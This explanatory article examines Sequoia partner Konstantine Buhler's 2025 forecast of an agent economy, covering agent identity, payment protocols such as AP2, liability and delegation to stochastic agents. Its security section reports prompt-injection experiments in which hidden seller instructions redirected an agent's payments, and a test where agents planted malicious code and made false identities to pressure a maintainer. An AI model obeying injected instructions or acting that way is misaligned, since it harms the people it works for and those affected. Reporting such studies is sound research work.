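# Konstantine Buhler's AI Ascent 2025 talk on the agent economy

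## The talk and its forecast of an agent economy

Konstantine Buhler, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, forecast an "agent economy" in a talk in San Francisco on 2 May 2025. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, rather than only answering a question. Buhler expects them to transfer resources, make transactions and keep track of whom to trust, alongside people who do the same.

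Buhler studied AI in college and graduate school and worked as an AI researcher before investing in technology companies. On his Sequoia Capital profile page, *Konstantine Buhler*, he says he looks for businesses that gather customers and data and then use algorithms to serve those customers better.

### The keynote

The talk was the last part of the opening keynote at AI Ascent, Sequoia's annual conference for people who build AI companies. More than 100 founders and researchers came to the third conference, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), and the day's speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Three partners gave the keynote, which lasted about 28 minutes. Pat Grady spoke on the size of the market, Sonya Huang on the current state of the technology, and Buhler on what would come later. Sequoia Capital released the recording on 7 May as *AI's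 Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* (2025) and wrote in the video's description that the rise of AI agents "will create an entirely new economic paradigm".

Buhler's part depends on a claim in Huang's. According to *AI at the Frontier* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed account that the Japanese company Timewell produced with the help of AI, Huang described models that had learned to reason through a problem, use outside tools and direct other agents. A model without those abilities can recommend a purchase but cannot make it itself.

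### From one assistant to many agents that trade

Buhler had presented an earlier version of the sequence the year before, in the opening remarks at AI Ascent 2024. According to the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *The AI opportunity* (2024), he said that productivity revolutions follow a pattern in which a person works first with a tool, then with a machine assistant, and then with a network of machines. His example was the harvest. The sickle is more than 10,000 years old, the mechanical reaper dates from 1831, and he described a modern combine harvester as tens of thousands of machine systems working together. He saw his own writing following the same pattern. Instead of asking one AI model a question, he now asked three, GPT-4, Mistral Large and Claude 3, and had them work with and against each other to get a better answer.

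The harvester illustrates coordination well, but it is a poor model of trade because its parts have one owner and one driver and do not charge each other for their work. The 2024 sequence therefore stops short of an economy.

In December 2024 Buhler gave an interview to Bloomberg, which is available in translation in Wallstreetcn's *Sequoia Capital's latest insights* (2024). He defined an agent as AI that completes a task for its user, whereas earlier systems only explained how to do it. One of his examples was XBOW, a company whose agent attacks a website with the owner's permission, finds the weak points and reports them. He predicted that from 2025 onwards interest would move to networks of agents that cooperate and even compete.

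The May 2025 talk went further, forecasting that agent swarms, groups of agents that divide up and coordinate a task, will mature into an agent economy "in the mid to long term", according to ProductGeeks' newsletter summary, *Nature doesn't like vacuum*. Fighter's World, in *Key Takeaways from Sequoia AI Ascent 2025*, reports a similar progression from machine networks to swarms that can transact, and adds that people stay at the centre of it.

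A single agent can do what a chatbot does and also take actions. A swarm can also divide the work, with one agent searching for suppliers while another checks the budget. Both agents can still work for the same firm and spend the same money, in which case the firm bears the loss whichever one makes a mistake. An economy seems to add separate interests. In the written accounts, Buhler does not say that the agents must serve different owners, but Hamamoto lists creditworthiness among the things they would assess about each other, and that would mean very little between two agents sharing a bank account.

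In an invented example, a small company needs 40 office chairs, and its purchasing agent asks several suppliers' agents for prices and delivery dates. So far the agents have only exchanged information, so nobody owes anything and a wrong answer wastes a little time. Then the purchasing agent accepts an offer of $180 a chair, which comes to $7,200, with $2,160 due on ordering and $5,040 on delivery.

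Now the supplier needs to know that the agent had authority to spend the company's money. Money has to move from one account to another. The supplier has promised a delivery date and could miss it, and if only 36 chairs arrive, both sides need the same record of the order. In that case, the company's agent should hold back part of the second payment and rate the supplier lower next time. This one order contains all the elements of Buhler's definition. The payment is a transfer of resources, the accepted offer is a transaction, and the record of the missing chairs lets an agent judge whom to trust. Buhler named persistent identity, shared communication protocols and security as the three technical requirements for an agent economy.

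Some evidence suggests that agents cannot trade through conversation alone. In Strange Loop Canon's *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, a blogger had agents bargain directly with one another to see whether talking could replace money. It worked on a very small scale, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded, in what the blogger called "the absolute simplest setting". The number of possible negotiating pairs helps explain why, since it rises from one with two agents to 28 with eight and 66 with twelve. This is one informal experiment, and better models may do better. But real markets have the same problem, and they handle it with posted prices and a common currency, so that buyers don't have to negotiate with everyone.

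The idea of software that trades is also much older than the talk. *Markets and Computation*, a 1988 paper by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. In these systems, pieces of software, from small programs to large running expert systems, would use market mechanisms to pass information, access and resources among themselves. By 2025, the software doing the trading could be a language model, which can read an ordinary contract or a supplier's email. In principle, it can therefore deal with people and companies that never rebuilt their systems to trade with software.

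### Work, companies and the economy

Buhler expected the change to reach individual work first of all, then companies, then the economy as a whole. For the individual, the gain is leverage, the amount of work one person can get done through agents. The cost is less certainty about each result, which is why he paired the forecast with advice about a "stochastic mindset". He did not assume that taking the person out always helps. In the December interview he described Rox, a company that makes agents for salespeople, which had built a feature that wrote and sent emails by itself. Rox removed the automatic sending and got better results with a human salesperson in the process. (Wallstreetcn gives the improvement as 333 times, a figure that may well have suffered in translation.)

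Buhler predicted that companies would produce more with fewer people. In 2024 he had shown a chart of how many workers a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, needs to bring in $1 million of revenue. The number was falling, and he expected it to keep falling. He described this as "faster and fewer," but added that the point was to do more, not less.

That chart is weaker evidence for agents than it looks. Workers per million dollars of revenue can also fall because prices rise, companies shift work to contractors, or software companies replace manufacturers in the index. Large companies were already employing fewer people per dollar of revenue before anyone had a working AI agent, so the chart doesn't show how much agents will add to the trend.

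The extreme case is the "one-person unicorn", a private start-up worth at least $1 billion that would have a single human worker, with agents doing the rest of the work. The idea goes back to the previous conference. The website Glasp, in its summary of Sequoia Capital's 2024 remarks, listed "one-person enterprises" among the results to expect from AI. None had appeared by May 2025. Hamamoto reports that Buhler acknowledged this but said companies were growing faster with fewer people than ever before. Some other summaries are less careful. InnMind's *Decoding Sequoia's AI Playbook* (2025), written for founders of AI and cryptocurrency start-ups, presents the one-person unicorn as something the agent economy could make possible, without mentioning that an earlier prediction had not yet come true.

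A company can also be valued at a billion dollars with far less than that in revenue. If investors value it at 20 times its yearly revenue, it needs $50 million of revenue to become a unicorn. With one worker, it would have 0.02 workers per million dollars on Buhler's chart. If investors become more optimistic and pay 100 times revenue, $10 million is enough, so the first one-person unicorn could appear without any improvement in agents.

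The account of the wider economy is the least detailed. Hamamoto describes a long-term vision in which agents and processes join into large collectives that resemble neural networks, the webs of simple connected units on which modern AI runs, and these collectives remake organisations and economies. It is hard to say what that would look like in practice. Buhler's 2024 remarks are more concrete. He pointed out that software and televisions had become cheaper, while college tuition, medical care and housing had risen far faster than inflation, and he hoped AI would lower costs in these areas. This is plausible for the part of those costs that goes to labour, but much less so for housing, where land makes up much of the price.

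Whether "more from fewer" means fewer jobs depends on demand. Suppose agents double what each worker produces. A company that then sells twice as much keeps everyone, but one that sells only 50% more needs a quarter fewer people. Buhler's optimism rests on the first case, and the written accounts of the 2025 talk contain no estimate of how much sales would grow.

### Grady's market estimate is a separate claim

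The trillion-dollar figure in the video's title comes from Grady's part of the keynote, though several summaries conflate it with the agent economy. Grady's argument starts from cloud computing, the sale of software over the internet. In 2024 he said that the whole software market was worth about $350 billion around 2010, with only $6 billion of that in the cloud, and that cloud revenue was $400 billion in 2023. Cloud software replaced other software, but he argued that AI could replace services, the work that customers now pay people to do, so AI's starting market was "possibly tens of trillions" of dollars.

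Summaries of the 2025 talk suggest that he was more cautious. ProductGeeks reports that he said the AI market is at least ten times the size of the software market at the start of the cloud transition, which would be about $3.5 trillion by his own 2024 figure. Fighter's World gives ten times a $4 trillion cloud market, and also a comparison with $10 trillion of American software and services. These figures are inconsistent, since ten times $4 trillion is $40 trillion. The $4 trillion is probably a mistake for the $400 billion that Hamamoto reports.

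Grady could be right about all of this even if no agent ever paid another. When a law firm subscribes to Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, the money may come out of a budget for human labour, and it counts towards Grady's market. A person at the law firm can still choose the product, sign the contract and approve the invoice. Agents could also trade with each other without creating a large market, since millions of tiny purchases might add up to very little money. Evidence that AI companies earn a lot therefore supports Grady but has almost no bearing on Buhler's forecast.

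### Why continuous operation matters

Sequoia Capital's *The Always-On Economy*, an essay written after the Super Bowl of February 2025, which it mentions, gives a reason to expect economic change from agents well short of human-level AI. Many services stop when the people who provide them go home, so customers wait and equipment stands idle, but software can run at all hours. According to the essay, mixed systems of people and agents will remove much of this waiting over the next five to seven years. A small business would answer customers at any hour, a candidate with a job and children would interview at 10 pm, and time zones would matter less. People would handle the cases that the software passes up to them.

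The chair order illustrates the connection with trade. If the purchasing agent sends its request at 11 pm and a person at the supplier reads it at 9 the next morning, the agent has saved its owner some typing but hasn't sped up the order. The wait disappears only when both sides have something that can answer and commit. A company therefore has a reason to adopt an agent once its customers or suppliers have one, which is probably the best argument that agents will end up dealing with each other.

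Most of the essay's examples are far from being agents in the talk's sense. Viz.ai detects strokes in hospital scans around the clock, in 40% of American hospitals by Sequoia's count, and Verkada's software monitors security camera footage. Both are useful, but they alert a person, who decides what to do, and neither buys or sells anything.

Finance is the exception. Electronic market makers such as Citadel Securities use algorithms to decide when to buy and sell, which was the nearest thing to an agent economy when Buhler spoke. But those algorithms trade inside institutions that people built over many decades. Exchanges identify their members, and clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, make sure that both sides get what they agreed. Trading hours also depend partly on rules. Sequoia Capital calls the result of algorithmic trading a 24/7 marketplace, but the New York Stock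 Exchange's main session in 2025 ran from 9:30 am to 4 pm on weekdays, even though the computers could have traded all night. A company that wants an agent to buy chairs has no exchange or clearing house behind it, so the success of trading algorithms is only limited evidence that purchasing agents will work.

Buhler was speaking as an investor to founders, and Sequoia holds stakes in companies that would gain if the forecast came true or if enough customers believed it. The investments listed in his profile include XBOW and Rox, his examples in the Bloomberg interview. They also include Verkada, Citadel Securities and Ent, which sells security for work done by people and AI. He had good access to what such companies were building, but he also had good reason to choose the ones that were doing well.

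### What could prove the forecast wrong

Buhler's predictions differ a great deal in how far anyone could check them.

| Prediction | When | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of agents become the focus of AI | From 2025 (Wallstreetcn) | Visible adoption, though with no stated threshold |
| Agents form an economy | 5 to 10 years (Hamamoto); "mid to long term" (ProductGeeks) | No stated measure |
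| Companies need fewer workers for the same revenue | Already happening, and continuing | Workers per $1 million of revenue |
| A one-person unicorn appears | No date | One worker and a $1 billion valuation |
| AI remakes work, companies and the economy | No date | No stated measure |

The central prediction has a rough date but no measure of what would count as an agent economy. The range of five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035, comes from Hamamoto and may be more specific than what Buhler said. The lack of a measure is the bigger problem. Defined loosely, the agent economy existed before the talk, since trading algorithms were already moving money between firms. A strict definition could require agents to handle a large share of all buying and selling, but if that hadn't happened by 2035, a defender could still say it was on its way.

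The forecast of a one-person unicorn has the opposite problem. Such a company would be easy to recognise, apart from disputes over whether contractors count, but the forecast has no deadline, so the lack of one so far can't show that it was wrong. The forecast about the number of workers per million dollars is the easiest to check, but that number could keep falling for the same reasons it fell before agents existed.

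A fairer test would track from year to year the share of all purchases in which software on both sides agreed on the terms and completed the payment without a person approving the individual deal. It would have to exclude financial exchanges, where this was normal long before 2025, as well as standing orders and automatic reordering, where a person set the terms in advance and the software only carries them out.

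## What agents would need in order to trade

Buhler's three requirements are persistent identity, communication protocols and security. They roughly match what a supplier has to do when a stranger's agent orders 40 chairs. The supplier must find out who is ordering, agree on terms in a form both sides can use, and protect itself against being cheated. By late 2026 engineers had made the most progress on the parts that resemble ordinary payment technology, and much less on telling whether an agent will behave well.

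### Persistent identity

According to ProductGeeks, Buhler said an agent needs a lasting personality and understanding of itself, and also a lasting understanding of the person it serves. Trade also requires proof of whom the agent acts for.

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software saves it and supplies it later. An agent's character therefore depends on the model, its written instructions and its stored notes, and the owner can change any of these. Suppose the chair supplier has dealt with a purchasing agent 40 times and trusts it. If the company then switches to a cheaper model, the agent keeps its name and notes but may bargain differently or misread delivery terms, so the past dealings are no longer a good reason to trust it. Even an unchanged agent can lose track of what it is. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model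 Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The usual ways to give an agent memory are long context windows and retrieval, which Fighter's World describes as partial solutions. A context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once. A long one can hold months of emails, but the software must resupply them for each task, which costs money, and the model may miss a detail buried in them. Retrieval is more selective. Software cuts stored documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts each new request into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the context window.

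Retrieval can miss passages that matter but don't resemble the request. A search for "order 40 office chairs" will find last year's chair order, but perhaps not the email saying that the company is moving to a smaller office. If one note sets a budget of $200 a chair and a later one cuts it to $150, both resemble the request, and the agent has to work out that the second replaced the first. Retrieval also leaves the model unchanged, so an agent can read about its last mistake without having learned from it as an experienced buyer would. Buhler described this kind of self-learning, along with true memory, as a major challenge. Self-learning probably matters more for a personal assistant than for a purchasing agent, which can do a lot with a well-kept order file.

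An agent with a consistent character and a good memory still needs a way to show that it is authorised to spend the company's money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports on a workshop whose participants warned of a "traceability crisis". Today's login and record-keeping systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable person takes each action, but an agent's work can pass through several tools and organisations.

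The main remedy is the digital signature. The agent's operator keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures to attach an agent's identity to the requests it sends to a website, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

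Common standards are still in development. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords, announced a working group on how agents should identify themselves. According to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (2026), the group is also working on delegated authority, which would let an agent prove what its user has allowed it to do.

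A signature can't show that the same model is still using the key, or that the model is any good. This may not matter much for buying chairs, since the supplier mainly cares whether the company will pay. Companies often replace human purchasing clerks, and the orders remain valid.

### Communication protocols

Buhler compared the protocols agents need to TCP/IP, the internet's rules for exchanging data between computers on separate networks. He wanted protocols that could carry information, value and trust, according to ProductGeeks. TCP/IP carries only information. As Gurumurthy explains in *The Scaffolding of Trust*, it delivers packets of data in order, while other systems look up website names and confirm that a name belongs to its claimed owner. None of these systems checks whether the owner is honest. Online shops took payment mostly through card networks that banks had built before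 the web existed. This history is a reason to expect several protocols for agents, each with its own job.

That is roughly what has happened. Stripe's session *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, with engineers from three companies, covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for finding tools, the Universal Commerce Protocol for checkout, and MPP and x402 for payments between machines.

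Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools, in November 2024, and Buhler called it a step in the right direction. Ten applications that each work with 20 tools could need 200 separate connectors without a shared standard, but only 30 with one, because each application and each tool needs just one connector. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that lists available functions such as "check stock" or "place order". The model picks a function, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

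MCP can therefore carry an order, but it doesn't make the order safe to accept. The essay *Predict before you read* points out that MCP doesn't solve the problem of trust between organisations. The company running the server still has to check who is calling, keep records and decide what callers may do.

### One purchase from start to finish

Payment standards deal with part of that problem. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which is developing common specifications from it and a contribution from Mastercard. According to AP2's introduction, existing payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. An open mandate of either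 kind sets limits for the agent, while a closed one approves one exact order.

Suppose an office manager wants the agent to buy the 40 chairs while she is away, and the supplier takes the whole $7,200 at once. Under version 0.2, which AP2's *Flow Examples* set out, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with limits, such as a budget of $7,200 and a particular card.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows the limits to the manager. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so that other agents can't use them. The manager can now leave.
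3. The agent puts together an order with the supplier, whose system signs a record of it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that exact order and signs them with its own key. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, ties them to the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details. That company checks them against the manager's limits and issues a token that stands in for the card.
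6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which checks that the order is unchanged and within the limits, then starts the payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the payment approval belongs to this order. Signed receipts go back to the agent, and the credential provider and card network get copies of the one for the payment.

The card network then settles the payment between the banks as usual. If the order breaks a limit, the supplier can return an error, and the manager can approve the order herself.

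The design treats the agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checking, so a model that follows a fraudster's instructions hidden on a web page still can't exceed the budget. It can make bad purchases within the budget, however. An order for 40 wobbly chairs at $179 each could pass every check.

Version 0.2 also falls well short of Buhler's agent economy. It has no rules for one shopping agent to pass its authority to another, which a swarm would need if one agent chose the chairs and another paid for them. The supplier also doesn't need an agent, because an ordinary online shop can do its part.

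### Few agents are paying yet

OpenAI and Stripe developed another standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the feature in September 2025 and removed it on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce* attributes the removal to weak performance and adds that most merchants with apps in ChatGPT seem to send customers to their own websites to pay. TechRound reports that people were researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there, and the president of the shopping platform Shopify said that only about a dozen of its merchants were using the AI tools. Instant Checkout was a weak test of agents that trade by themselves, because the shopper approved each purchase.

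In the autumn, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people were still using AI to shop but not yet to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, published in October 2026, found that 90% of surveyed merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently follow a visit from an AI through to a purchase. Merchants' figures may therefore miss some sales, but Visa is well placed to notice if agents are paying by card in large numbers.

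Agents may be able to buy things even if adoption of these standards is slow. The consultant Aaron McPherson, in American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, argues that agents will be able to use websites designed for people, so AI companies needn't build special connections. If so, the comparison with TCP/IP overstates how much agents need new protocols. But an agent that clicks "buy" like a person leaves no signed record of what its user allowed, and the shop may not know it sold to an agent.

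Very small purchases are a more promising case for new protocols. Few people would want to approve thousands of payments of a fraction of a cent, and the fee on a card payment would be larger than the payment itself. Stripe notes that agents already pay for data and services from other software. With x402, a server responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays and resends the request with proof of payment. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks a currency such as the dollar.

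### Security and trust

Buhler argued that security and trust matter much more when the parties don't meet face to face, and he expected a large industry to grow around them. Signatures and spending limits protect against forged orders but are much less useful against agents that choose badly or cheat. Both problems have appeared in experiments.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customer agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their proposals and paid. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search worked perfectly, but all of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did, so in such a market the chair supplier would gain more from faster servers than from better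 chairs. When the researchers had some sellers hide instructions in their messages, GPT-4o sent all its payments to those sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. These models are now more than a year old, and the difference between them suggests that resistance can improve, although fraudsters can look for customers with weaker agents.

Anthropic's office shop had similar trouble and lost real money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Newer models and better tools mostly stopped the losses in a second phase later in 2025, so at least some of the trouble came from the agent's limited ability.

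Deception is harder to attribute to a lack of ability, and it can corrupt the records that others use to judge an agent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with some safeguards switched off, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But an agent that can create false identities can also use them to give itself good reviews, which would ruin any simple reputation system.

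### Markets that people may not understand

Brunnermeier worries most about what he calls asymmetric understanding, where explaining an agent's decision to a person might not help because the agent's way of deciding doesn't translate into human concepts. This differs from asymmetric information, which economists have long studied. In that case, for example, a seller knows that a chair is faulty and the buyer doesn't, but the buyer would understand the problem if someone explained it.

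He defines understanding relative to a question. The question specifies the answer someone wants, the changes in circumstances under which it must still hold, and an acceptable error, ε. A picture of the world, M, counts as understanding if no correct but more detailed picture, M′, would change the answer, a, by more than ε under any relevant change i, so that ‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε. Suppose a supplier expects an agent to pay on time because it has done so 40 times. If a more detailed picture would show that the agent stops paying once the supplier depends on its orders, the supplier could predict the agent's behaviour but didn't understand it.

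Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. The scenario also fits a trading system better than a purchasing agent, whose deals consist of prices, quantities and dates that anyone can read. His proposed precautions include segmented markets, which would keep a working human alternative.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also discusses the boundary between agent markets and human ones. The paper classifies agent economies by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. The researchers expect a vast, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, and recommend designing markets deliberately, for example by using auctions to allocate resources. But an agent in a completely sealed market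 couldn't buy office chairs, and such a market would exclude people, whom Buhler's agent economy includes by definition.

### Law, liability and redress

ProductGeeks, Fighter's World and the machine-made notes in Coconote's *AI Market and Future Outlook* (2025) all list Buhler's three requirements. None of these sources mentions legal liability or people losing control of agents. Only Fighter's World mentions alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its users intend, and it describes alignment as a manager's task of keeping agents in line with business goals.

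Agents would probably also need a way to settle liability. AP2's introduction lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable for a wrong or fraudulent payment. The protocol produces signed evidence for a dispute but leaves the method of resolving it to others. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), Visa's Pavan HS says agents also raise questions about service after the purchase.

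If only 36 chairs arrive, the signed records show what the company ordered, and it can dispute the card payment as it would today. The case is harder if a supplier hides instructions on its website that trick the agent into choosing its overpriced chairs. Every signature is genuine and the order fits the manager's limits, so the evidence seems to favour the supplier. Better cryptography can't settle whether the company, the developer or the supplier should bear that loss.

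Some of the necessary law already exists. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. Law can also forbid a deal that both sides want, and an identity check wouldn't catch this. In the second phase of *Project Vend*, the shop's agents favored fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until an employee pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

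The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is more hopeful about what agents could settle among themselves. It argues that governments regulate nuisances such as a neighbour's leaf blower partly because it is hard for people to find each other, state exact terms and secure a deal, and that agents could remove those difficulties. But easier bargaining doesn't make anyone keep a promise, and somebody still has to decide first whether the neighbour must pay to make noise or the people next door must pay for quiet.

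For very small trades, reputation may be enough. An agent that pays a fraction of a cent for bad data can stop buying from that seller, so Buhler's three requirements might suffice. For a $7,200 order, the supplier needs someone it can sue. The agent has no money of its own and could come back tomorrow under another name, so the agent's identity has to lead to a person or company that can pay.

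## The stochastic mindset and the management of agents

Buhler advised founders and managers to adopt a "stochastic mindset", the habit of planning for outputs that are probably right rather than certain to be right. Even an agent with a proven identity and a safe way to pay will sometimes make mistakes, such as buying the wrong chairs.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Conventional software is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input and the same stored data give the same output. A spreadsheet that multiplies 40 chairs by $180 shows $7,200 every time. Some programs vary, such as a music player that shuffles songs, but only because a programmer deliberately added randomness.

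A language model's output is usually stochastic, or subject to chance. The model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% when T is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and near zero the first token is practically always chosen. Even then, small rounding differences on busy servers can change which token is chosen when the top scores are close, and one different token early on can change all the text that follows.

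The talk used the example of asking a machine to remember a value. According to Fighter's World, traditional software returns the value exactly, while an AI may recall it differently each time. An agent that has read about a budget of $7,200 might later report $7,200, $2,700 or "about $7,000". There is no reason to accept that uncertainty, since the agent can store the number in an ordinary database and look it up. Much of the work of managing stochastic software is deciding which parts of a job should be deterministic.

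Variation is also different from error. An agent could write three different emails to a supplier, all of them correct. A spreadsheet with the wrong tax rate gives the same wrong answer every time, and a language model that has misunderstood a contract can do the same. Lowering the temperature makes such a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Variation does indicate error when a question has only one right answer, so if ten attempts at a sum give ten different totals, at least nine are wrong.

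### From drafts to delegation

The phrase came from Gabriel Hubert, a co-founder of Dust, which makes software for building AI assistants at work. He used it in late 2024 on a Sequoia podcast that Buhler and Grady hosted. In the transcript, *Dust's Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, he contrasted calculators, which give the same result for the same keys, with AI that answers the same question slightly differently each time. He was content with a draft that wasn't always right, as long as it saved him time "many, many, many times over".

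Hubert's version is modest, since a person reads the draft before anything happens and a bad one wastes a few minutes. Buhler extended the idea to delegation in the Sequoia essay *The Stochastic Mindset*, apparently from January 2025, since it mentions that month's CES technology show. The essay describes a move from "minimal leverage" and complete certainty about a task to full leverage and much less certainty, and compares it to the difference between doing a job yourself and delegating it.

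The comparison with delegation is useful, although "100% certainty" is an exaggeration because people make mistakes in their own work. A manager who asks a colleague for a report doesn't know exactly what they will get, and organisations have long experience of handling that uncertainty.

Buhler doesn't expect better models to remove the uncertainty, because people will keep asking for more than the models can reliably do. He also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that AI systems become less predictable the more they reason. This seems right for work at the limit of what models can do. On a fixed task, such as copying the total from an invoice, errors could become so rare that nobody needs a special mindset for them.

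The essay also claims that people who work with uncertain outputs will question them more and think more scientifically, and that unpredictability can be useful in itself, "a feature, not just a bug".

### The evidence from Go

Buhler's evidence for the second claim comes from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the essay cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as finding that human players' moves then became significantly more novel. Other accounts of the study agree. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says the study found a marked increase in new openings and better moves in games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* adds that greater novelty went with better decisions. It also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new kind of program, didn't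 improve significantly, while players with access did.

None of this shows that chance is useful. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. The move surprised people because it was strong and broke with tradition, and a fully deterministic program could have surprised them just as much. Human players may also be copying machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have come much closer to an algorithm's choices since 2017, and a copied move can still be new to human play.

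Go players also find out from the result of the game whether an idea works. A company that gets a surprising sales plan from an agent may wait a year for the result and then not know what caused it. The Go study is therefore good evidence that people can learn from AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they benefit from outputs that vary.

### What a manager of agents has to know

The talk paired the stochastic mindset with a "management mindset", which ProductGeeks describes as a shift from doing individual work to managing complex systems and decisions. This includes understanding what agents can and cannot do. ProductGeeks summarizes the tradeoff as "More Leverage, Less Certainty".

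In the chair company, the manager could let an agent collect prices, since anyone can check a price in seconds. She might not let it choose a chair for an employee with a back injury, because nobody would discover a bad choice for weeks. The decision to delegate depends on how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure does and how quickly someone would notice.

In an invented example, a person completes 10 tasks a day at 99% accuracy, while agents complete 100 at 85%. Each correct task adds 1 point and each error subtracts c points. The person scores 9.9 − 0.1c a day on average and the agents score 85 − 15c, so the agents score higher only if c is less than about 5.

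Now suppose the person checks the agents' work instead of doing tasks, and each check takes a fifth as long as the task. She can check 50 outputs a day, and the company throws the other 50 away. Suppose she also catches 40% of the errors, roughly the rate that Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found among people supervising a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. If the company discards the errors she catches, 42.5 correct tasks and 4.5 errors remain.

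| Cost of an error | Person alone | 100 unchecked agent tasks | 50 checked agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 70 | 38 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 40 | 29 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 8.9 | −65 | −2.5 |

Checking is a waste when errors do little harm and worthwhile once the harm per error exceeds about 4. But with a reviewer this fallible, the person does better working alone once the harm exceeds about 7.4. If checking took as long as doing the task, she could check only 10 outputs and would be better off doing the work herself.

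Those averages don't show the effect of errors that agents share. If the 100 tasks fail independently, the number of errors has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6, so most days have between 8 and 22 errors. But if all the agents run on one model and misread the same instruction, they could all be right on 85% of days and all wrong on the other 15%. If each error costs 3, the company would gain 100 on a good day and lose 300 on a bad one. The average daily gain is still 40, but a small company might run out of money before the good days make up for the bad ones.

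Shared errors also weaken automatic checking. A second agent that independently catches 85% of mistakes would cut 15 errors to an average of 2.25, but a copy that tends to make the same mistakes might catch none. A person has a better chance, since checking a handful of outputs could reveal a mistake repeated in all of them.

### Software companies have more output and less review

Programmers have used agents more heavily than almost anyone, so their work is the best available test of Buhler's bargain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed per month.

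Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer to 44.3. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI raised output by about 12% at first, and to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. AI may also have caused some of the remaining increase, which affected all developers at once. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

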